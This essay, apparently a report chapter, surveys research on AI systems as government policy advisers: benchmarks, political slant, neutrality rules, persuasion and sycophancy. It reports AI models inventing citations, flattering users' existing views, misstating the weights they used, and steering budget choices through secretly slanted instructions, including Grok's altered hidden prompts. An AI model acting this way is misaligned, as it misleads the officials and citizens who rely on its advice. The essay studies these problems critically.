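Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, had three models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3) write recommendations from evidence in 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Two people had read each report and picked out the passages of evidence and the recommendations its human writers drew from them. Experts with experience of government policymaking then rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave these about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the human recommendation. They judged about 60% actionable, meaning that an agency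 could put them into practice.

It is hard to say whether 60% is good, because the researchers don't give a comparable figure for the human recommendations. People had also done the hardest part, which was finding the relevant failures in long reports. All the reports were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The study shows that a model can turn a known failure into a sensible proposal, but agencies can carry out useless proposals too.

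*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) scores proposed solutions against the text of existing Chinese and English policies, so a model can do well by faithfully applying a bad policy.

The test on Romanian bills has a similar problem. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models descriptions of 15 proposed laws and asked them to write the official explanation that accompanies each bill. Each model wrote five explanations per bill, and another language model rated how closely they matched the real ones on a scale of 1 to 5. The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 4.6, and the three from Meta between 3.75 and 4. Longer answers tended to get higher ratings, which may account for part of the gap. One of the best-rated models, Claude Haiku 4.5, often found the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented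 article numbers and wrong dates.

An official explanation presents a bill as its sponsors want others to see it, so a model that correctly predicted that a bill would fail would get a low mark when marked against one. The models did best on procedural changes and on bills that carried out EU directives, which follow familiar templates. They did worst on bills with unusual domestic motives, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution. In those cases they wrote plausible reasons that had little to do with the real ones, an error that a busy legislator could easily miss. Fifteen bills are too few to establish a pattern.

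Barnett and colleagues built a system that searches through combinations of policies. Members of the public had proposed actions against three harms of generative AI in the news. The 31 proposals against one of these harms, political manipulation, can be combined in 2³¹ (over two billion) ways. The researchers searched the combinations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best ones, mixes them and makes small random changes. For each combination, a model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force, and a model rated how severe and widespread the harm seemed. These ratings correlated fairly well with people's ratings, at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how many people the harm affected. A combination's total score rose with the reduction in harm and with public support, and fell with cost, which the researchers estimated themselves.

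When only harm counted, the search picked 11 actions on average, often including some that the researchers had ruled out as legally or technically impossible. When harm, cost and public support counted equally, it picked one or two. But Barnett and colleagues make clear that the score measures perceived harm, and the model that rewrites the story determines how well the policies work in it. If the model writes that fact-checkers defeated a manipulation campaign, fact-checking gets a good score even if it wouldn't work in reality. The researchers intend the method for choosing which options to evaluate properly, and it may be useful for that. A run costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days, far less than a trial.

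### An AI mayor in a simulated epidemic

Only one of the five studies let the AI's decisions affect what happened next, and only in a simulation. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) put GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, in the role of mayor of a city of one million people. From the sixth week of an epidemic, the model received the latest case numbers every week, forecast the next week's cases and chose how far to shut down businesses, from 0% to 100%. Each simulation covered a year.

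In the simplest version, an infected person stays infectious for 10 days and, early in the outbreak, infects an average of 0.2 people a day, so each case leads to two more. A shutdown level *G*, between 0 and 1, multiplies transmission by 1 − 0.8*G*. To stop the early growth, the mayor has to halve transmission, which requires *G* = 0.625.

In the more realistic version, people also become careful when cases rise. This divides transmission by 1 + 0.0005*C*, where *C* is the recent number of daily cases. At 1,000 cases a day, this caution cuts transmission by a third, and a shutdown level of about 31% is enough to stop the growth. But when cases fall, people relax and the virus spreads faster again, so the mayor can't rely on their caution to last.

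The AI mayor tended to react only after cases had risen. The researchers then added a paragraph to the prompt explaining how infections multiply, how immunity slows them and how people respond to restrictions and risk. The mayor acted earlier, and total cases over the year fell by about a third in both versions. The researchers also averaged the choices of ten copies of the mayor. Without the paragraph, this raised cases by about a third in the simple version, perhaps because a single copy that lifted all restrictions could pull down the average. With the paragraph, the ten copies together roughly halved cases. Here and in the forecasting contest, adding more systems helped only when those systems were good.

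So a fairly weak model can make good use of a correct account of cause and effect. The researchers designed the simulated world and described it accurately in the prompt, so the model didn't have to work out that account itself. The adviser in Shulman's COVID-19 example would have had to do so from patchy hospital reports while experts disagreed. The simulated case numbers were also perfectly accurate and arrived on time. The researchers scored infections and forecasting errors but not the harm from closing businesses, so a mayor who closed everything all year would have kept infections very low and scored very well.

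### Other places, changed behaviour and unwritten knowledge

Even if AI systems learned a great deal about the effects of past policies, critics could raise three older objections to applying that knowledge. These objections also apply to human advisers, so the practical question is whether AI systems would handle these problems better than the people they would assist.

A policy that works in one place may fail in another. Suppose trials show that rent help prevents 30% of evictions among households that have had a temporary setback, such as a lost job, but only 5% among households whose rent is permanently too high for them. In a city where 80% of the households at risk have had a setback, rent help would prevent 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% of evictions. In a city where only 20% have, it would prevent 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. An adviser that knows a city's mix of households can adjust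 the prediction for it, and an AI system could do this for hundreds of trials and cities at once. But it can't adjust for a difference that nobody has recorded, such as how strictly local judges apply the law.

People also change their behaviour in response to a policy, so patterns in past data may disappear once a government relies on them. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. If landlords learn that the council pays overdue rent, some may raise rents or go to court sooner. AI systems may be able to account for some of these changes, since the AI mayor in the epidemic simulation handled changing behaviour better after reading how people react. Real governments would have to find out how people react, and small trials may not show this. Landlords in a large city are unlikely to raise rents because 200 tenants get help, but they might if every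 tenant could get it. Testing the policy across some whole cities and not others would capture more of these reactions.

The hardest objection to answer is that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten. Friedrich Hayek used a version of it against central planning in 1945. A caseworker may know that tenants throw away official letters unopened, in which case a scheme that depends on letters will fail even if research supports it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster's essay, replies that judgement from lived experience matters less than it seems to, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long, and an AI system has time to do that analysis. A system made by Preseen, a company the forecaster works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's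 travel plans for another.

These examples show how well AI can find obscure documents, but not whether it can learn what nobody has written down. A better reply is that AI can ask people what they know. A chatbot like the one Liu and colleagues used could interview every caseworker in a city within days. It would still have to ask the right questions, and a caseworker may not want to tell a government chatbot that the scheme's managers are incompetent.

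### A trial that would settle the question

Several governments could jointly test whether AI predicts the effects of policies better than their own advisers do. They would choose policies they were willing to introduce in districts picked by lottery, such as help with rent. Before each policy began, AI systems, experienced officials and academic specialists would each forecast the average outcome in districts with the policy and in districts without it, and register their forecasts with an independent body. The organisers would also register forecasts from a simple rule, such as assuming that each policy will have the average effect of similar past ones, to check whether any forecaster does better. No model could have memorised the results, because they wouldn't exist yet.

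The main score would depend on the difference between the two forecasts. Suppose the districts with rent help average 40 evictions and the others average 50, so the policy prevented 10 per district. An AI system had forecast 42 with rent help and 43 without, and the officials had forecast 60 and 70. The AI would have won an ordinary forecasting contest because it was closer on both numbers. But the officials would get the better main score, because they correctly predicted that the policy would prevent 10 evictions per district, while the AI predicted one.

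The trial would need to cover many policies. If an AI system came closer than the officials to the measured effect in 26 cases out of 40, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 4% of the time. For 65 cases out of 100, the figure is about 0.2%. Each policy would also need to be tested in enough districts to measure its effect reliably, since otherwise the measured effects would be mostly noise.

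The same trial could test the three objections. The organisers could repeat some policies in another country, assign others to whole cities, and measure the results again after three years. They could also give one copy of an AI system the published research, and another copy the same research plus interviews with local staff. If the second copy predicted the results much better, governments would know that unwritten knowledge matters and that AI can use it once somebody collects it.

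If AI systems did better at predicting outcomes but not at predicting the effects of policies, governments should use them to plan budgets and hospital beds, but not to choose between policies. If they did better at both, a minister who ignored their predictions would need a good reason. No such trial could include decisions that a country makes only once, such as whether to go to war or leave a trade bloc. For those decisions, a good record on smaller policies might be the best evidence available, but it would be weak.

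## Whether a recommendation can be neutral between political values

Even an adviser that forecast every effect correctly would still have to judge which effects matter most. Suppose a finance minister is choosing between two tax reforms and everybody accepts the forecasts (the figures are invented). Policy A raises average income by 2% and does nothing for the poorest fifth of households. Policy B raises average income by only 1%, but it raises the income of the poorest fifth by 4%. One way to compare them is to give each policy a score:

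score = *w* × (gain of the poorest fifth) + (1 − *w*) × (average gain).

Here *w* is the weight given to the poorest fifth, from 0 to 1. Policy A scores 2 − 2*w* and policy B scores 1 + 3*w*. They tie at *w* = 0.2, and A scores higher below that value and B above it.

As in the homelessness example, the adviser that picks *w* has made the political choice, and no value of *w* is neutral. Even setting it at 0 is political, because average income rises by the same amount whether an extra pound goes to a millionaire or a cleaner, and many people don't think those gains are equally valuable. Setting it at 0.5 gives equal weight to two measures that somebody had to choose. A voter who cares most about carbon emissions, or about letting people keep what they earn, would say that the formula measures the wrong things.

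### Problems that people define differently

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) calls a problem "wicked" if, among other things, people disagree about what the problem is, because each description of it already points to a solution. Someone who thinks homelessness comes from a shortage of cheap housing will want more building, while someone who blames addiction will want more treatment. An AI adviser asked how to reduce homelessness has to choose a description of the problem before it can compare policies, and it may do so in its first sentence without anyone noticing.

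Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation, where everyone can tell when the work is finished. Work on a wicked problem such as urban poverty has no clear end, so planners stop when they run out of money or patience. Solutions to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and planners can't experiment freely, since a city can't build a motorway just to see how it works.

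Many policy questions have answers that people can accept whatever their political values. The error in Estonia's gambling bill was an error regardless of one's views on gambling, and people of all parties can agree on what makes a good forecast of hospital admissions. An AI system can recommend answers to such questions without making a significant political judgement. Many other decisions are partly technical and partly political. Choosing sites for ambulance stations takes technical analysis, but officials must also decide whether to cut the average wait or the longest wait, which may be in a remote village.

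### Systems that learned a policy from an objective

In 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, which learned to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Simulated workers with different skills gathered materials, traded them and built houses, learning by trial and error how much to work. A second learning system adjusted the tax rates to get the highest score. Its tax schedules scored 16% better than the best alternative the researchers tried, a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

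The researchers defined the score as equality multiplied by productivity, which sets an exchange rate between the two. A tax schedule that shrinks total income by 10% still scores higher if it raises the equality measure by more than about 11%, since 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1. The researchers had therefore decided how much income a country should give up for equality before the machine found the tax rates.

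In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried to get an AI system's objective from the public. Players in an online game received unequal sums of money and chose how much to pay into a common fund, which grew before a rule shared it out. The researchers used simulated players that imitated real ones to train the AI to find the rule that would win the most votes. Real people then played under the AI's rule and under rules designed by people, and a majority voted for the AI's. It rewarded players for the share of their money they had put in, which helped those who started with little, and gave almost nothing to those who put in only a small share.

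Voters supplied the values here, so this is an improvement on the AI Economist. But the researchers still decided that a majority vote should settle the matter. A majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly, and children and future generations can't take part. The game also involved only one outcome, money.

The Habermas Machine, another DeepMind system, looks for wording that a divided group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting procedure combines the predicted rankings to select one statement. The members then criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

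More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The method is useful for finding where people agree, but a statement can win wide support by leaving the most disputed question unresolved. People who would set *w* at 0.1 and people who would set it at 0.3 can all endorse a statement that tax reform should help the poor without holding back growth.

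A larger American study tested whether a single text can satisfy people on opposite sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer by how much each side approves of it. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the rest, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. They asked 7,434 people to rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

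| Type of answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

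People approved of a balanced answer almost as much as one that agreed with them, though some objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided answer they liked. So an account of a dispute can be neutral in a sense that researchers can measure. But the balanced answers won approval by not choosing a side, so a minister who asked whether to adopt A or B would get a fair account of both but no recommendation.

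### Political slant in current models

In most tests, models lean left when they take a side, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the test. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test that put political questions to the models behind several chatbots and limited each answer to 30 words. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Grok, which Elon Musk markets as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them.

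AI models look more centrist in tests outside the United States. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models complete 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues, which produced about 148,000 texts. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

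*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a study of Swiss politics, is closer to policy advice because it compares models' answers to general political questions with their choices on real proposals. Barmettler first gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and the models agreed most with left-wing parties. He then had leading models vote on 48 national referendums, using the government's official summaries. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

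GPT-5.4 may have recalled some of the results, which could explain part of the change. The referendums dated back to 2021, and it sided with the winners in 47 of the 48. If it was recalling results, it would look centrist whenever the centre had won. Two other models were biased against change, which a left-right scale would not detect. Grok voted yes only three times and Mistral's model only eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A government that asked them about reforms would mostly get advice to change nothing.

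IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes an October 2026 test in which Convovo, a research studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. OpenAI's model also searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Each model had in effect selected which issues should count before it compared any candidates, much as an adviser picks the measures that go into a score.

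### Why developers and outsiders get different results

Developers' own figures look far better. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any of five signs of political bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. But that is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and homework. If one response in 1,000 dealt with a contested political question (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

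Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, and checks whether a model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, but GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time, so favouritism probably had little effect on the scores. The more important limit is that a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one when asked what to do.

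Outsiders' tests can exaggerate slant too. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeats the Post's test and removes its restrictions one after another. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's results | 80% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions on style or length | 34.0% | 9.3% |
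| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, a position that few Republicans hold, so an answer that rejects conquest is poor evidence of left-wing bias. The essay also points out that a model that reports the evidence against tariffs will look left-wing in today's America, although most Republicans used to cite the same evidence.

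Even so, a model's answers can mention both sides every time and still steer the reader to the same one. Under the fairest conditions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, compared with 29.5% of Claude's.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a good answer. The Post's scoring favours answers that present both sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training (2026)* instead uses an AI judge to reward answers that reach a genuine conclusion, so that models don't learn to avoid taking a position. Gemini offered arguments on both sides even about conquest, which suits the Post's measure but might score badly with the AI judge.

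Tests that make a model choose are the most informative for policy advice, because a recommendation is a choice. OpenAI objected that the Convovo test used the interface for software developers, while the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to name a candidate. That is less reassuring for governments than for voters, because governments often build their tools on the developer interface and write their own instructions.

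The same product can also lean differently for different users. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers had 160 people put political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory of past conversations on and off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that answers moved towards the user's party when memory was on, though the overall effect of memory on slant was only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Two coalition ministers from different parties could still get slightly different advice from the same product.

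Slant may not be the largest problem in every country. Lucau and Voicu conclude from their test on Romanian bills that a model's ignorance of local politics poses a greater risk to legislators than a stable ideological lean.

### Government demands for neutral models

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order as forbidding manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The order takes this example of dogma from its opponents' politics, so the neutrality rule itself looks partisan.

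The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An adviser that recommended policy B and stated that it had set *w* at 0.3 would arguably comply. The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, since a model can pick up a slant from its training text without anybody intending it.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires new contracts to include the two principles and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for the results of bias tests, but the memo sets no test or passing score, so a seller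 can choose a test on which its model does well. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Later rules have made the principles easier to enforce without making them clearer. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause in March 2026 and revised it in June after industry objected, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations welcomed many of the changes but asked the agency to drop the neutrality provision. They argued that the draft leaves "objectivity" undefined and lets the government judge models by its own benchmarks, so an administration could press developers to change their models to suit its politics. In October the Pentagon issued its own standard contract language, which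 gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

EPIC's worry is reasonable. The two principles can also conflict, because a truthful answer about tariffs or vaccines may favour one party, and an official who dislikes it can call it biased. China is more open about its aims. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", which is clearly not a neutral standard.

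### Making the values visible

An adviser that can't be neutral can at least show which values it used. In the tax example, the most helpful advice would be to choose B if the minister gives the poorest fifth more than 0.2 of the weight, and A otherwise. The minister then makes the political choice and can defend it in public. Governments have done something similar without AI. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising policies, suggests weighting an extra pound for a household on half the typical income about two and a half times as heavily as an extra pound for a typical household.

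Slant can enter through the forecasts even when the weights are published. If the adviser predicted that B would raise the incomes of the poorest by 2% instead of 4%, B's score would fall to 1 + *w*, and B would win only if *w* were above 0.33. A minister who had settled on 0.3 would switch to A without knowing that political slant in the forecast had changed the result. A language model may also state a weight that it didn't use to reach its answer.

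Another remedy is for the adviser to give the best option under each of several sets of values, such as those that put growth, the poorest, or lower emissions first. This suits wicked problems better than a single formula, since each set of values can come with its own description of the problem. The result still depends on which options the adviser considers. Suppose a policy C would raise average income by 1.5% and the incomes of the poorest fifth by 3%. C beats both A and B when *w* is between about 0.14 and 0.33. If the adviser leaves C out, a minister with a weight of 0.25 will choose B without learning that a better policy exists.

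A government could also consult advisers with different slants and have each look for the others' omissions, as opposing lawyers do. A rival adviser that favoured compromise would have a reason to find policy C. But it is hard to get advisers that really differ. In Barmettler's questionnaire, agreement was 92.3% among leading models from different companies, compared with 88.6% among politicians of the same party. Lucau and Voicu also cite research in which debates between AI systems drifted to the left even when the researchers had assigned the systems opposing identities. The Convovo result suggests that Grok and OpenAI's models would disagree more on American party politics, but a minister who can choose between them may listen to the more agreeable one.

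The remedies work best together. A conditional recommendation shows the minister which part of the decision is a political choice, and rival advisers check the forecasts and the list of options it relies on.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that only democratic institutions can choose the weights. His broader aim is a "scrutable" state, whose actions courts, legislators and the public can understand. He thinks AI could help by translating technical records and exposing the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. He would require agencies to keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they use, and to go through a new public process when a change to a model amounts to a change in the rules. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems.

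Caputo divides agencies' decisions into three types. In routine cases, such as benefit claims, agencies apply fixed criteria, and AI could improve these decisions considerably. Technical rules, such as air quality standards, draw on a large body of evidence, which AI could make easier to follow. High-profile trade-offs between values, such as privacy against security, need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply. An AI system that claimed to resolve these trade-offs would risk "values laundering", or hiding a political choice behind an appearance of neutral calculation. Caputo wants AI to identify who would gain and lose from each option and leave the choice to elected institutions.

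The principle is sound, but the boundary between the last two types is hard to draw. Caputo says that technical rules involve deciding how much cost is justified for a given reduction in risk, which is a trade-off between values. The US limit on fine particles in the air is a single number, yet changing it took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. Legislators can't vote on every such number, and Caputo acknowledges that Congress often fails to settle even the major ones. It would be more practical for legislators to approve weights for whole classes of decisions, which agencies and their AI systems would have to use.

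### Measuring the weights a model uses

Researchers could measure a model's values more directly than by asking it about politics. They could show it several hundred invented pairs of policies like A and B, each pair with a different value of *w* at which the better choice changes. If the model recommended the growth policy whenever that value was above 0.35, and the policy for the poorest whenever it was below, it would be acting as if *w* were about 0.35. The researchers could then attach party names to the policies, translate the questions and vary the instructions. If the model's weight stayed the same and matched the one it gave when asked, officials could trust it to apply a weight they chose. If the weight changed when the party names were swapped, officials could not rely on any weight the model claimed to use.

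A second experiment could adapt Stray and colleagues' method to recommendations. Supporters of rival parties would rate either a plain recommendation or a conditional one that shows the weight at which the choice changes. If both sides approved of the conditional version about equally, governments would have a workable standard of neutral advice, even though people would still disagree about the right weight. If one side rejected it for measuring the wrong things, the problem would be wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense, and ministers would do better to ask for several rival briefings than for a recommendation.

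## Whether AI advice can manipulate people or be manipulated

Somebody may slant an AI adviser on purpose, but any slant affects policy only if the advice influences the people who read it. The adviser could persuade those people or manipulate them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

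Suppose the finance minister from the tax example asks an AI system about policies A and B. The system might persuade the minister to choose A with a long list of facts. It might pick up hints that the minister already prefers A and give mostly reasons to agree. Its owner might have instructed it to favour A, which would cut the owner's taxes. Or a lobby group might have published many web pages praising A, which the system then read. In all four cases the minister gets a well-written brief recommending A, and may be unable to tell which of these happened.

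### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

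| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. This cut the AI's lead over them by about a third. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters.

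The models' advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when restricted. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This matters for policy advice because a ministerial brief is also a long list of factual claims, which a minister's staff can check only if they have time.

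In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The effects on political opinion faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading protects voters who talk to a chatbot long before an election, but not a minister who signs a decision the same afternoon.

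Persuasion was much weaker when hidden in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

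The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up naturally, which is probably not often for most people. But a finance minister's AI adviser would discuss economic policy every day, so it would have far more chances to argue for a policy.

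Election campaigns have also struggled to get attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterms and finds hardly any. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Simon also thinks attention is harder to get than agreement. But politicians who consult a chatbot already give it their attention, so this evidence is less reassuring about governments than about voters. Germany's digital minister consults one for an hour or two a day.

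### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to favour what its user already believes. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. It might make ministers less willing to change their minds.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill, or judging a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first discussed the task with a chatbot for a few minutes. Some got an ordinary chatbot, and others got one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

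The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were supportive. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by about one standard deviation. Yet the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would widen the gap.

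Both findings can be true because people already know most of the arguments for their own side. In an invented example, a minister who favours policy A knows five arguments for it and one against. A chatbot gives the minister six arguments for A, including those five, and four against. The minister learns one new argument for A and at least three against it. The advice is biased towards A, but most of the arguments that are new to the minister are against it.

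A more sycophantic chatbot might raise eight arguments for A and two against. The minister would then learn three new arguments for A and one or two against, and the moderating effect would disappear. Roughly this happened in the experiment, where the more sycophantic chatbot gave supportive arguments 77% of the time and the gap between the two sides stayed about the same as with no chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so it wasn't just pulling everyone towards the middle. Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies some reason not to sell it. But none of the participants had publicly announced a decision beforehand. A minister who has already promised a policy on television may ask only for arguments in its favour, and so may never see the arguments against it.

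### Instructions from the owner

A few lines of hidden instructions to a chatbot can change how people divide public money, at least in an experiment. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide leftover funds among four services. Participants showed a draft budget to a chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

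| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

On a budget of £10 million, the Democrats moved about £840,000 out of education and welfare. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since they didn't differ clearly from the changes made by people who used the neutral chatbot. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of the decision. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. In the tax example, this would be like changing the weight *w* without mentioning it.

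About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't, though the sample was too small to be sure. In a second task on unfamiliar subjects, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties towards the liberal side on topics that liberals usually support, so telling a model to be neutral doesn't guarantee a neutral effect.

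A model's instructions may matter more than its usual political slant. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side moved people towards that side, while the same models without such instructions had no detectable effect. If that holds for governments, the people who write an AI adviser's instructions deserve at least as much attention as its score on a political questionnaire.

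Commercial products have contained such instructions. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk's company xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics, including baseball. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it started publishing them.

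Governments also shape the answers that models give. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers should keep a list of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95% of them. The standard also limits refusals on a separate list of questions that the model should answer, so that developers can't comply by making it refuse everything sensitive. A foreign government that builds its AI adviser on a Chinese model may inherit some of these restrictions.

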